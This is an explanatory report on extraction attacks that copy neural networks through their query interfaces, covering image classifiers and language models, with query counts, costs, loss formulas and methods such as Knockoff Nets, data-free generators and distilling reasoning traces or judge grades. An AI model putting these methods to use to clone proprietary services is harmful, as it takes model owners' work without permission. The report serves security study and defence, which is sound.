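# Function extraction attacks on neural networks and why they cost less than extracting the training data

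## What can be taken from a neural network through its interface

In a function extraction attack, the attacker sends inputs to a neural network, records its outputs, and uses them to build a second model that behaves in nearly the same way, without seeing inside the first. An attacker with the same access may also try to recover the numbers inside the network (parameter extraction) or the text and images its developers trained it on (training-data extraction). Building the approximate copy usually takes the fewest resources of the three. The reasons for this, and the exceptions, depend on how a network computes and how much of that computation its owner exposes.

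A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers in it. In the notation of *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020) it is $f_\theta: X \to Y$, where $X$ is the set of possible inputs (say, images), $Y$ the set of possible outputs (say, names of objects), and $\theta$ the adjustable numbers, or parameters. The computation runs through a series of layers. Layer $i$ takes a list of numbers $a$ from the layer before it and computes

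$$f_i(a) = g_i(A^{(i)}a + B^{(i)}).$$

The layer's parameters are its weights, in the table $A^{(i)}$, and its biases, in the list $B^{(i)}$. The function $g_i$ is fixed in advance and is often the ReLU, $\max(0, x)$, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. To set the parameters, developers run training examples through the network, measure how far the outputs are from the right answers, and shift every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error, repeating this many times.

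A neural network stores what it has learned only in its weights. The international standard *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (ISO/IEC, 2022) classes such systems as subsymbolic AI, which relies on "an implicit encoding of information" that can come from experience or raw data. Symbolic AI, by contrast, manipulates symbols according to explicitly defined rules. A rule-based program for assessing loans might contain the line "refuse if repayments exceed 40% of income", which anyone who obtained the program could read. A network doing the same job might have thousands of weights, none of which contains the threshold. An attacker would find no rule to steal, but one who only wants the answers doesn't need a rule, because a copy can give the same answers while being as unreadable as the original.

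Companies commonly sell access to a network and keep the network itself. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses*, describe the usual arrangement: customers send inputs to a cloud service, typically pay per query, and see only what comes back, with the architecture (the number and kind of layers) and the parameters hidden. How much comes back varies. The last layer of a classifier produces one raw score, or logit, for each class, and a formula named softmax turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities:

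$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

Suppose a network's logits for a photograph are 2 for "cat", 1 for "fox" and 0 for "dog", which give probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9%. One service might return all three probabilities, and another only the label "cat". An attacker who sees the label learns which class scored highest. The probabilities also show that the network rated the animal as more fox-like than dog-like, which is information about how it sorts animals in general. A chat model returns generated text instead, and a long answer may carry far more information than a label.

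An attacker with physical access to the hardware can infer a network's weights by measuring power consumption while the network runs. Such attacks bypass the interface and require different kinds of resources.

A neural network's interface can leak more than the answers a customer has paid for. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* notes that cryptographers expect a cipher to keep its key secret even when an attacker chooses the inputs and studies the outputs. They design ciphers to meet that test, but ordinary neural network training includes no step meant to prevent such leaks.

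### Function, parameters and training data

The function is the mapping from inputs to outputs, and extracting it means building a copy that reproduces this mapping, usually approximately. MITRE's *Extract AI Model*, an entry in the ATLAS catalogue of attack techniques against AI systems, describes the procedure. The attacker queries the target model repeatedly, collects its answers, and uses them as labels to train a separate model offline. RAND's *Model Extraction*, an entry that accompanies the *AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool* by Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues (2026), defines the attack as "duplicating a model's functionality through queries". With language models, this procedure is called distillation when the target's owner permits it.

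Parameter extraction aims to recover a network's weights and biases. An attacker cannot be sure of getting the original values from outputs alone, because many different sets of parameters compute the same function. For example, if a ReLU neuron multiplies its input $x$ by 2 and the next layer multiplies the neuron's output by 3, the result is $6x$ for positive $x$ and 0 for negative $x$. Weights of 4 and 1.5 give the same results, so no query can distinguish the two pairs. The order of the neurons within a layer is also arbitrary, so a layer of 100 neurons has $100!$ (about $10^{158}$) indistinguishable arrangements. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) explains that the best possible outcome is a network that behaves identically to the target, which is as good as the original for nearly every purpose an attacker could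 have.

Training-data extraction attempts to recover the examples a model was trained on. It can work because models memorise some of these examples closely enough to reproduce them. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks published by the US standards agency NIST, defines it as the ability to extract a generative model's training data "by prompting the model with specific inputs". The definition does not specify how much data, so it includes an attack that recovers one person's email address and would also include one that recovered every document in the training set. Here "full data extraction" means recovering the whole training set, and any comparison of costs has to distinguish it from partial extraction.

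An attacker can also use membership inference to test whether a record they already have was in the training set. Model inversion works backwards from the model's outputs to its training data. According to MITRE's *Invert AI Model*, an attacker could reconstruct training data from the confidence scores that an interface returns. Vassilev and colleagues, however, write that inverting a classifier yields images that resemble the training images in content but cannot directly reconstruct the training data. This more cautious account seems safer to rely on, since a typical face for a class gives an attacker much less than the photographs themselves.

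Sources define "model extraction" differently. MITRE and RAND use it to mean making a functional copy, the glossary of Vassilev and colleagues defines it as an attack that extracts details of the architecture or the parameters, and Jagielski and colleagues apply it to both. A claim that model extraction costs little may therefore be true of a functional copy and false of the weights. The distinction between extracting a model and extracting data is clearer. In *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, Wang and Luan (2026) class model extraction as leading from one model to another, and training-data extraction, inversion and membership inference as leading from a model to data. Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu (2025) make the same distinction in *Securing AI Systems*, a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute. MITRE lists both groups under one parent heading, *Exfiltration via AI Inference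 API*, which makes sense for a defender with a single interface to guard but does not indicate their relative cost.

An attacker who has parameters equivalent to the target's can run them, and so also has the function. The minimum cost of extracting the function therefore cannot exceed that of extracting the parameters, apart from the trivial expense of running them. The definitions don't establish a similar ranking between the function and the training data, because having one does not give an attacker the other. A good copy of the network does not include the examples used to train the original, and the complete training set is not enough to reproduce the target's exact function. *In Model Extraction, Don't Just Ask 'How?'* (Jagielski and Papernot, 2020) reports that running a developer's own training procedure twice on the same data produced two different networks, because of random starting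 values, the random grouping of examples, and irregularities in the arithmetic of graphics processors. The claim that copying the function costs less than recovering the training set is therefore empirical and needs evidence.

### Accuracy, fidelity and functional equivalence

The effort needed to copy a model depends on how good the copy has to be, which can be measured in several ways. Accuracy is the share of test inputs on which a model gives the correct answer. Fidelity is the share on which the copy gives the same answer as the target, right or wrong. If a target and its copy each classify eight of ten inputs correctly but err on different inputs, both have 80% accuracy, while the copy's fidelity is 60%.

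| Inputs | Target | Copy | Same answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6 | right | right | yes |
| 7 and 8 | wrong | right | no |
| 9 and 10 | right | wrong | no |

Both models have an accuracy of 80%, but they agree on only six of the ten inputs, so the copy's fidelity is 60%. If the copy had erred on inputs 7 and 8 as the target did, its accuracy would still be 80% and its fidelity would be 100%. A copy that was right on all ten would have an accuracy of 100% and a fidelity of 80%. The two goals conflict when the target is imperfect, because reproducing the target's mistakes raises the copy's fidelity but lowers its accuracy.

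Jagielski and colleagues formally define accuracy and fidelity for a target $O$ and a copy $\hat{O}$, each of which returns a label. Accuracy is the probability that $\hat{O}(x) = y$ when an input $x$ and its true label $y$ come from the model's intended task. Fidelity is the probability that $\hat{O}(x) = O(x)$ when $x$ comes from some chosen distribution of inputs. A copy may agree with its target on almost every ordinary photograph but disagree often on deliberately distorted ones, so a fidelity figure means little without a description of the test inputs.

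Functional equivalence is the limiting case, in which $\hat{O}(x) = O(x)$ for every possible $x$, and the complete outputs match, not just the labels. A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels with 256 shades can take $256^{784}$ forms, roughly 1 followed by 1,888 zeros, and almost all of them look like static. Natural images are a tiny fraction of these, which is why Jagielski and colleagues consider high fidelity on natural data much easier to reach than equivalence. Sampling cannot establish equivalence. They show that even with both sets of weights, deciding whether two networks are equivalent is NP-hard, meaning that no known method does it efficiently in all cases. Vassilev and colleagues use the term more loosely, for a copy with similar performance at the prediction task. This requires only similar accuracy, which an attacker can achieve with far less effort.

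### Why attackers want a copy, and what they pay for it

Which measure matters depends on the attacker's purpose. Jagielski and Papernot distinguish theft from reconnaissance. A thief wants the model's usefulness without paying for it. MITRE mentions attackers who want to avoid paying for each query, and RAND adds those who build imitation products to compete with the original. The thief saves the cost of development. Jagielski and colleagues cite a Google model of 340 million parameters, small by present standards, whose hardware cost 61,000 US dollars per training run. They add that finding the right design often costs more than the final training, and that collecting the data is a further expense. A thief needs accuracy, so the copy with 60% fidelity in the example above would serve a thief as well as the target does.

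In reconnaissance, an attacker copies a model to prepare for another attack. The attacker might use the copy to find adversarial examples, which are inputs altered so that a model misclassifies them, and then send the successful ones to the target. This works better the more of the target's errors the copy shares, so the attacker needs fidelity. A copy that disagrees with the target on four inputs in ten would often mislead the attacker. Wang and Luan point out that a copied model can also help in recovering training data, in which case the work of extracting the data includes making the copy.

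Six units of cost recur in what follows.

- Queries: how many inputs the attacker has to send and get answered. The query budget is the most that the attacker can afford or that the service will answer.
- Money: fees for the queries, and the price of hardware or of renting it.
- Computation: the work of training the copy, or of solving for the weights.
- Prior data: what the attacker must hold before starting. Training a copy normally takes a stock of unlabelled inputs similar to the target's own. Jagielski and colleagues assume an attacker with part of a public set of 1.3 million images, facing a target trained on a billion proprietary ones.
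- Expertise: an attacker can train a copy with generic methods, whereas attacks that achieve functional equivalence need techniques specific to the type of model.
- The risk of detection: every query leaves the owner something to notice, and an owner who notices can cut off access.

The units overlap, most obviously where a service charges per query. Counting queries separately from money is still useful, because prices change and a query count from an old experiment keeps its meaning. An attacker who has plenty of suitable data, or who spends more computation on each answer, may need fewer answers from the target. A low figure in one unit is therefore hard to interpret without the figures for the others.

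RAND judges the overall difficulty of model extraction to be low to moderate and the consequences to be high. It gives the example of an attacker who collects thousands of input-output pairs from a language model and trains a copycat "at a fraction of the original cost". RAND does not say what that fraction is or how closely the copycat matches the original. The rating applies to services without safeguards such as access controls and query limits, and RAND expects extraction to be harder where outputs are complex, as in models that control machines.

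## Training a copy of a classifier on its answers

To copy an image classifier, an attacker gathers a stock of images, has the target label them, and trains a second network on the resulting pairs of image and answer. Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2018), in *Knockoff Nets*, call these pairs a transfer set. With $O$ for the target and $B$ for the query budget, the transfer set is

$$\{(x_i, O(x_i))\}_{i=1}^{B}.$$

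The attacker then chooses an architecture for the copy, which can differ from the target's, and trains the copy until its answers on the transfer set are close to the target's. Measuring fidelity requires querying the target on more images, which the copy has not trained on. In *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, a review of 47 papers on copying image classifiers, Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025) recommend counting any images that the target labels for validation as part of the query budget.

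"Close" needs a definition that a training program can work with. The usual choice is the cross-entropy between the two models' outputs:

$$L = -\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\sum_{k=1}^{K} O(x_i)_k \,\log \hat{O}(x_i)_k.$$

Here $O(x_i)_k$ is the probability that the target gives to class $k$ for image $x_i$, and $\hat{O}(x_i)_k$ is the copy's probability for the same class. For each image, the inner sum (with its minus sign) is smallest when the copy's probabilities equal the target's, so reducing $L$ brings the copy's outputs closer to the target's. Developers train ordinary classifiers with the same formula, using a human annotator's label in place of the target's output, so the attacker needs no special technique for this step.

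### What probabilities add to a label

If the service returns only a label, the attacker writes it as a list with 1 for the named class and 0 for every other class. This is called a hard label, and a full list of probabilities is called a soft label. The table shows how much the difference matters by giving the loss of three possible copies on the earlier photograph, which the target rates as 67% cat, 24% fox and 9% dog.

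| Copy's probabilities (cat, fox, dog) | Loss with the hard label "cat" | Loss with the soft label |
|---|---|---|
| 67%, 24%, 9% | 0.40 | 0.83 |
| 67%, 9%, 24% | 0.40 | 0.97 |
| 98%, 1%, 1% | 0.02 | 1.53 |

The copy in the first row matches the target exactly. With a hard label, its loss is no lower than that of the second copy, which swaps fox and dog, and much higher than that of the overconfident third copy. With a soft label, the exact match has the lowest loss. An attacker who sees only hard labels can learn that the animal looks somewhat like a fox only indirectly, by sending many similar photographs and finding where the answer changes from "cat" to "fox".

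A list of probabilities also carries more information than a label. A label from three classes carries at most $\log_2 3$, or about 1.6, bits, and a label from 1,000 classes about 10 bits. A list of 1,000 probabilities contains 999 independent numbers, since the last follows from the others, and each may have many digits. Not all of this information helps in training, because most of the probabilities will be close to zero. Attackers sometimes enlarge the small ones before training. Jagielski and colleagues raised each probability to the power $1/T$, with $T = 1.5$, and rescaled the results to add up to 1. This would turn the photograph's 67%, 24% and 9% into about 56%, 29% and 15%, making the lower-ranked classes count for more in the loss.

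### The first attacks on commercial services

The first attacks on commercial prediction services depended heavily on the confidence scores returned with each prediction. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) attacked models they had trained in their own accounts on Amazon and BigML. Both services let customers upload data, train a model on it and query the result. Two Amazon models took 650 and 1,485 queries to copy, and two BigML models took 1,150 and 4,013. All four copies agreed with their targets on every input tested. The longest attack lasted about 35 minutes, most of it spent waiting for the service to respond. BigML charged at least 0.10 to 5 US dollars per 1,000 queries, depending on the subscription, so the largest attack would have cost a customer between 40 cents and 20 dollars at those minimum rates.

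The Amazon models were logistic regressions, which have so few parameters that an attacker can solve for them with equations. The BigML models were decision trees, which sort an input through a sequence of yes-or-no questions, and Tramèr and colleagues used the confidence values to tell the branches apart. They then tested withholding the confidence values as a countermeasure. Using only labels, they still produced copies that matched the target on more than 99% of the input space for several types of model, but some types, including neural networks, needed up to 100 times as many queries.

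Near-perfect copying did not extend to large image classifiers. In the published version of *Knockoff Nets*, Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2019) report that the 2016 approach did no better than chance against their targets. A deep network has far too many parameters for a few thousand answers to determine, so the attacker has to rely on training, and the choice of images then matters a great deal.

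### Natural images from another source

Orekondy and colleagues assumed an attacker who doesn't know the target's architecture, its training data or even what its output classes mean. They built four targets, which recognise 256 kinds of object, 200 bird species, 67 kinds of indoor scene and five grades of diabetic eye disease. The attacker queried each target with images drawn from a public collection, either ImageNet's 1.2 million photographs or 550,000 from OpenImages. Any overlap with the targets' classes was accidental. ImageNet's categories covered 42% of the object classes but only 1% of the bird species and none of the grades of eye disease.

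Orekondy and colleagues found that random images from a different source still produced a copy that performed well, even when its architecture differed from the target's. This probably works because a classifier has to give some answer to every image. Softmax makes the probabilities add up to 1 whatever the input, so a bird classifier shown a sofa spreads probability across bird species. Those probabilities depend on the colours, textures and shapes that the network also uses to recognise real birds.

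According to *Efficient Defense Against Model Stealing Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023), the attack takes thousands of queries. In Knockoff Nets, Orekondy and colleagues made what they call a "reasonable knockoff" of a commercial image-analysis service for as little as 30 dollars. It is difficult to know how good that copy is, because, as Oliynyk and colleagues point out, an outsider may have no way to measure a copy's accuracy on the task a commercial model was built for. Jagielski and colleagues also classify Knockoff Nets as an attack that aims at accuracy, so its results are better evidence about theft than about attacks that need to reproduce the target's mistakes.

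The attacker in these experiments also started with a network already trained on ImageNet. So did all four targets, so the copy and target shared much of their knowledge before the first query. *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (2019), an independent study of the attack, lists public pre-trained networks among the attack's assumptions, together with a service that returns the complete probability list. According to a later survey, *Privacy Inference Attacks and Defenses in Cloud-based Deep Neural Network* (2021), that study confirmed that the attack works across different architectures, but only if both models were pre-trained. The 30 dollars therefore covers only the last stage of training, because someone else paid for the earlier stages and published the result. An attacker copying an image classifier can easily meet this requirement by downloading a free pre-trained network, but it could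 be an obstacle in a field with no good public models.

### Choosing images that teach the copy more

Random sampling wastes queries, for example by sending a bird classifier thousands of photos of dogs. Active learning, a family of methods for training with few labels, lets the learner choose which examples to have labelled. Usually, a human expert labels the examples, which all come from the task at hand. An attacker's pool of images, however, may have little to do with the task, so the attacker has to discover which parts of it are relevant.

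Orekondy and colleagues designed an adaptive strategy for this. They arranged the pool's own categories in a tree, from coarse to fine. At each step a program picks a category, sends some of its images to the target and computes a reward from the answers. Categories that earn more than the recent average become more likely to come up again. The reward combines up to three measures:

- Certainty is the gap between the target's two highest probabilities, which is 0.67 − 0.24 = 0.43 for the cat photograph. A large gap suggests that the image resembles what the target was trained on.
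- Diversity favours images that bring up classes the target has not named much recently, so that the program doesn't settle on a single class.
- The copy's current loss favours images on which the copy still disagrees with the target.

The certainty measure reverses a common rule in active learning, which is to query the examples the learner is least certain about, because the attacker first has to find images the target classifies with confidence. Orekondy and colleagues claim that the adaptive strategy uses queries better than random sampling only "in certain settings", so it does not replace random sampling in every case.

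An attacker can also save queries by copying the target's behaviour on only some of its classes. Oliynyk and colleagues describe a 2020 experiment by Okada and others that tested this. With the same query budget, the partial copy scored higher on those classes than a full copy did overall.

The largest savings in these sources come from already having the right images. Jagielski and colleagues gave the attacker the target's own training images without their labels, and used the target to label only a few of them. The copy learned from the rest through MixMatch, in which a network predicts labels for unlabelled images and trains on those predictions too. The targets were classifiers for two ten-class sets of small colour images, SVHN (house numbers photographed from the street) and CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles). The table gives the copies' fidelity on test images.

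| Target's task | Queries | Fidelity, training on labelled images only | Fidelity, with MixMatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 250 | 79.48% | 96.38% |
| SVHN | 1,000 | 89.87% | 97.45% |
| SVHN | 4,000 | 94.71% | 97.61% |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 53.61% | 88.79% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 73.96% | 91.39% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4,000 | 87.37% | 93.99% |

On both tasks, a copy trained using MixMatch and 250 queries performed better than one trained using 4,000 queries without MixMatch. With MixMatch and 4,000 queries, the SVHN copy's accuracy was within 0.3 percentage points of the target's 97.36%. However, the attacker already had the exact images that the target was trained on, which few real attackers would have.

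### Synthetic images

An attacker with few or no suitable images can make them. The earliest methods started with a few real images from the target's training set and repeatedly altered them slightly to map where the target's answer changes. *D-ADD* (2025), a paper on defending image classifiers, notes that these methods were meant to prepare adversarial examples, and that their copies are much less accurate than those of other attacks.

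Data-free extraction uses a third network, a generator, which turns random numbers into images. The attacker trains the generator to produce images on which the target and the copy disagree, and trains the copy to remove the disagreement. In symbols, with $G$ for the generator, $z$ for its random input and $d$ for some measure of the distance between two outputs, the attacker looks for

$$\min_{\hat{O}}\ \max_{G}\ \mathbb{E}_z\big[d\big(O(G(z)),\, \hat{O}(G(z))\big)\big].$$

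The images are often unrecognizable, but each one covers something the copy has not yet learned. *D-ADD* also describes a version in which the generator searches for images that the target classifies with high confidence.

Training the generator takes many queries. To improve an image, the attacker has to know how the target's output would change if each pixel changed a little. Without the target's weights, the attacker can't calculate this directly and has to estimate it by sending slightly altered copies of the image and comparing the answers, repeatedly throughout training. *Efficient Defense Against Model Stealing Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* contrasts the thousands of queries that Knockoff Nets uses with the millions that two well-known data-free attacks, MAZE and DFME, require.

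Oliynyk and colleagues found the same pattern across the literature. Data-free attacks that used millions of queries needed at least 100 for every image in the target's training set, while most other attacks needed one or fewer. For CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, 100 queries per image is 5 million queries. At Google's minimum price in 2016, which Tramèr and colleagues recorded as 50 cents per 1,000 queries, those would have cost 2,500 dollars, and the MixMatch attack's 4,000 queries would have cost 2 dollars. Oliynyk and colleagues doubt that such data-free attacks are a practical threat to models for complex tasks, partly because the experiments used such small images. Their review lists a 2025 paper by Hondru and Ionescu that aims to need few queries by combining active learning with images from a diffusion model (the technique behind many image generators). This kind of attack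 is data-free only in a narrow sense, because the diffusion model itself learned from real images.

### A target trained on a billion photographs

SVHN and CIFAR-10 are easy tests. Jagielski and colleagues also attacked one of the best image classifiers of its time. This target had 193 million parameters and was trained on 1 billion Instagram photographs that the attacker could not obtain. On ImageNet's 1,000 classes, its first answer was correct for 84.2% of images, and its top-5 accuracy, the share of images for which the correct class was among its five highest, was 97.2%.

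The attacker had ImageNet's training images but ignored their labels. In one version of the experiment, the attacker sent a tenth of the images to the target, about 130,000 queries, and in the other, all 1.3 million. Jagielski and colleagues trained copies with 50 and 200 layers on the target's answers. As a baseline, they trained the same architectures on the same images with ImageNet's ordinary labels, so any difference in accuracy comes from the answers and not the images. All figures in the table are top-5 accuracy.

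| Copy | Queries | Accuracy with ordinary labels | Accuracy with the target's answers | Fidelity with the target's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 layers | 130,000 | 81.86% | 82.71% | 84.18% |
| 200 layers | 130,000 | 83.50% | 84.81% | 86.36% |
| 50 layers | 1.3 million | 92.45% | 93.00% | 94.64% |
| 200 layers | 1.3 million | 93.70% | 94.26% | 96.24% |

Models trained on the target's answers scored higher than models trained on the ordinary labels in every case, by between 0.5 and 1.3 percentage points. The paper's text gives gains of 1.0 and 1.9 points for the smaller query set, without specifying the measure. Returning only the five highest probabilities made almost no difference. With 130,000 queries, the 200-layer copy reached 85.00% with five probabilities per answer, slightly more than with all 1,000.

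With 130,000 queries, the attack produced a classifier somewhat better than the baseline, which was the standard Jagielski and colleagues set for success, but much less accurate than the Instagram model it was meant to copy. The best copy, which also learned from unlabelled images by predicting how far each had been rotated, gave the correct first answer 64.5% of the time, compared with 84.2% for the target. The comparable baselines, trained on ordinary labels, reached 62.5% with the rotation exercise and 61.2% without it. Going from 130,000 images to 1.3 million raised accuracy by about ten points, far more than switching from ordinary labels to the target's answers did. The comparison understates the attacker's gain in one respect, because the baseline used labels that someone had already paid people to write.

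### How close training can get

More queries and better images do not bring fidelity to 100%. Jagielski and colleagues tested this with Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of clothing, giving the attacker the exact details of how the target was trained. They extracted the model repeatedly, changing only the random starting values and order of the training examples. Agreement was 93.4% on ordinary test images, 67.1% on adversarial examples and 60.2% on random noise. When they fixed both the starting values and the order, leaving only the irregularities of the graphics processors, agreement on ordinary test images rose to just 93.7%.

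The 93.4% figure comes from a task on which the models themselves were right about 90% of the time. It is not a general ceiling, since the SVHN copies reached 97.6%. The copies disagree on images for which the training examples leave the answer open, because each training run produces a different answer. Jagielski and colleagues found that agreement was easiest to reach on typical examples of a class. The disagreement matters little to a thief but more to an attacker using the copy for reconnaissance, because agreement is much lower on adversarial examples than on ordinary images.

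### Why the published results are hard to compare

One attack on CIFAR-10 used 250 queries and another used 5 million, and most of the difference comes from what each attacker had at the start. Oliynyk and colleagues argue that two attacks are comparable only if they assume the attacker has the same knowledge. They sort attacks by the images available (the target's own kind of data, other images from the same field, unrelated images, or none), by what the service returns (labels, probabilities, or explanations of its decisions), and by whether the copy has the target's architecture. This gives 24 combinations. A quarter of them had no published attack, and none had more than 11 of the 47 papers.

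When a researcher trains the target on one half of a dataset and the copy on the other half, some papers classify the attacker's data as the same kind as the target's, while others classify it as only similar. Oliynyk and colleagues put this case in the first category because the two halves have the same distribution. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) still splits data in this way, using 60% of each dataset to train the target and giving 20% to the attacker. This gives the attacker a better start than unrelated photographs would, so a figure from one setting can't be used to predict results in the other.

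The papers also measure success differently, and none of the usual measures appears in all 47. Many report accuracy without fidelity, and an accuracy figure means little without the target's accuracy for comparison. Twenty-nine papers do not report whether the copy started from a pre-trained network, although pre-training can account for much of the result, as it does in Knockoff Nets. In tests of whether adversarial examples carry over from the copy to the target, the changes to the images range from 0.01 to 0.9, and larger changes make success easier. Query counts are also ambiguous, because some papers give the number an attack needed and others give the maximum the researchers allowed.

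Oliynyk and colleagues recommend that researchers state all the attacker's assumptions before the experiment, compare a new attack only with earlier ones that make the same assumptions, and leave the standard test set unchanged. They ask researchers to report both accuracy and fidelity, and to give query counts relative to the size of the target or its training set. They also want researchers to test each component of an attack separately, try attacks on real services and against current defences, and publish failures. If earlier papers had followed this advice, we could list a fidelity and a query count for each way of choosing images. Reasonable order-of-magnitude estimates are thousands of queries for attacks using natural images and millions for most data-free attacks, but the fidelity they achieve depends on the experiment.

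Realistic query budgets may be much smaller than either. Oliynyk and colleagues cite a survey of deployed AI systems in which outsiders could not query most of the systems. Unlimited access was the second most common answer, and some systems allowed fewer than 100 or fewer than 1,000 queries. Only a small fraction of the experiments in their review used fewer than 1,000 queries, and most used between 10,000 and 50,000.

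The choice of targets is a further weakness. Forty-five of the 47 papers used CIFAR-10 or one of two sets of 28-by-28-pixel greyscale images, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and the most common target was a 34-layer network with a design from 2015. None tested an attack on a vision transformer or used one as the copy, although these networks, which divide an image into patches and relate them to one another, were among the leading image classifiers when the review appeared. The attacks have also changed little. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* still uses Knockoff Nets and the plain label-and-train procedure as its two methods. There is reason to expect the label-and-train procedure to work on newer classifiers, since it does not use the target's internal design, but the query counts and fidelities given here come from older and mostly smaller networks.

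## Copying the behaviour of a language model

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. An attacker who wants to copy one normally starts with a base model, which someone else has already trained on a large body of text, and fine-tunes it by continuing the training on prompts paired with the target's responses. The base model has already learned grammar, general knowledge and much else that the target also learned from public text, so fine-tuning only has to cover the differences between the two.

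The size of that difference depends on how much of the target's behaviour the attacker wants to copy. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes local imitation, which copies one task, from broad imitation, which aims to copy everything the target can do. For a single task, an attacker often has suitable prompts already or can generate them. Gudibande and colleagues took ten trivia questions with answers from a public test set and had ChatGPT produce 6,000 more in the same style. Broad imitation needs a far more varied set of prompts, and the copy must also behave like the target on prompts unlike any in that set.

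### The loss on generated text

Suppose the attacker sends a prompt $x$ and receives a response made up of the tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$. At each position the copy, with parameters $\theta$, gives a probability to every token that could come next. Fine-tuning lowers

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}),$$

averaged over all the attacker's prompt-response pairs. If a response has three tokens and the copy gives them probabilities of 50%, 80% and 90%, the loss is 0.69 + 0.22 + 0.11 = 1.02. Once training has raised the probabilities to 90%, 95% and 95%, it is 0.21. The sum covers only the response, so the copy learns to answer prompts and not to write them.

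The attacker trains the copy with the same cross-entropy loss used against image classifiers, treating the whole vocabulary as the set of classes and the token at each position as a hard label. The copy can still learn the target's probabilities if the attacker collects enough responses. If the target continues a certain kind of sentence with "large" 60% of the time and "big" 40% of the time, the responses will contain both words in about those proportions, and the average loss is lowest when the copy's probabilities match them. A 500-token response also provides 500 labels for one query, although many of them are easy to predict from the preceding words. If a service returns token scores, the attacker may be able to calculate the target's last layer from them, which is a form of parameter extraction.

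### Answers, reasoning traces and grades

An attacker can apply this loss to different parts of what the target writes. Take the question of what 12 pens cost at 3 for 2 euros. A final answer of "8 euros" gives the copy something to match but leaves it to find the method. A reasoning trace, the intermediate text that a model writes before its answer, would add that 12 pens make 4 groups of 3 and that each group costs 2 euros. With $r$ for the trace and $y$ for the answer, the loss becomes

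$$-\log p_\theta(r \mid x) - \log p_\theta(y \mid x, r).$$

Each step of a reasoning trace is easier to predict than the answer would be on its own. The copy also learns to write out such steps, so it does more computation on a hard question before answering. Traces are long, which raises the attacker's fees, and the attacker can only use them if the service shows them.

The target can also grade answers that it did not write. A score from 1 to 10 carries at most 3.3 bits, far less than a page of text, but the attacker can ask for scores on the copy's own attempts, including mistakes that the target would never make and that its responses therefore never illustrate. The attacker can then use the grades to train a reward model, a network $R$ that takes a question $q$ and an answer $a$ and returns a number. Sun, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *JUDGESTEALER*, give the common loss for a pair in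 which the judge prefers answer $a^+$ to answer $a^-$:

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(R(q,a^+) - R(q,a^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The loss is 0.69 if both answers get the same reward, 0.13 if the preferred answer's reward is higher by 2, and 2.13 if it is lower by 2. In reinforcement learning, the copy then writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Gudibande and colleagues trained only on the target's responses, but said that learning from the target's feedback might work better.

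### Copies of single-task services

*Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs* (Krishna, Tomar and colleagues, 2019) describes attacks on models built on BERT, a language model that Google had released publicly. BERT does not write text. Developers added a small output layer and fine-tuned the whole network for one task. The attacker did the same, but trained on the target's answers instead of the developers' data. The four tasks were judging whether a film review is positive, deciding whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another, finding the answer to a question in a passage, and answering yes-or-no questions about a passage.

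The attacker had none of the target's training data and built queries from Wikipedia text. A program made each question about a passage by picking random words from it, putting a word such as "what" in front and adding a question mark. The table gives the results, with costs that Krishna and colleagues estimated from Google's prices. Agreement in the table is what this report calls fidelity, measured on the tasks' real test questions.

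| Task | Queries | Cost (US dollars) | Target's accuracy | Copy's accuracy | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 67,349 | 62 | 93.1% | 91.4% | 94.9% |
| Sentence pairs | 392,702 | 388 | 85.8% | 77.8% | 82.2% |
| Answers in a passage (exact match) | 87,599 | 115 | 83.9% | 77.1% | 77.6% |
| Yes-or-no questions | 9,427 | 5 | 76.1% | 66.8% | 72.5% |
| Yes-or-no questions | 471,350 | 516 | 76.1% | 72.7% | 84.7% |

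The cheapest attack achieved little, since always giving the more common answer to the yes-or-no questions would be right 62.1% of the time. Withholding the probabilities lowered the copy's accuracy by less than one percentage point on each of the three tasks where Krishna and colleagues tried it. Strings of random words worked as queries for three of the four tasks, but training on them failed for the yes-or-no task. The film-review copy trained on random words reached 90.1% accuracy.

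Nonsense can serve as training data here because the copy's base model already represents language well. Krishna and colleagues tested this on the passage task by training a network that had not been pretrained on language. They scored it with F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping words. The network reached 79.5 when trained on the real questions with the target's answers, so it could learn the task. When trained on the Wikipedia queries, it reached only 58.9, against 86.1 for the BERT copy. A copy based on XLNet, a stronger public model than BERT, reached 89.2 using the same BERT target's answers. The attacker therefore gained more from a better base model than from matching the target's architecture. A better base model also helped more than some increases in the number of queries, since ten times as many queries left the film-review copy's accuracy unchanged.

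The copies matched the target much less closely on questions unlike the real test questions. The passage copy's agreement with the target was only 59.2 F1 on made-up Wikipedia questions of the kind used to train the copy. Krishna and colleagues also trained five targets that differed only in their random starting point, and these agreed with one another at only 53.0 F1 on such questions, compared with 90.4 on real ones. As with image classifiers, separately trained models disagree most on inputs that have no clear right answer.

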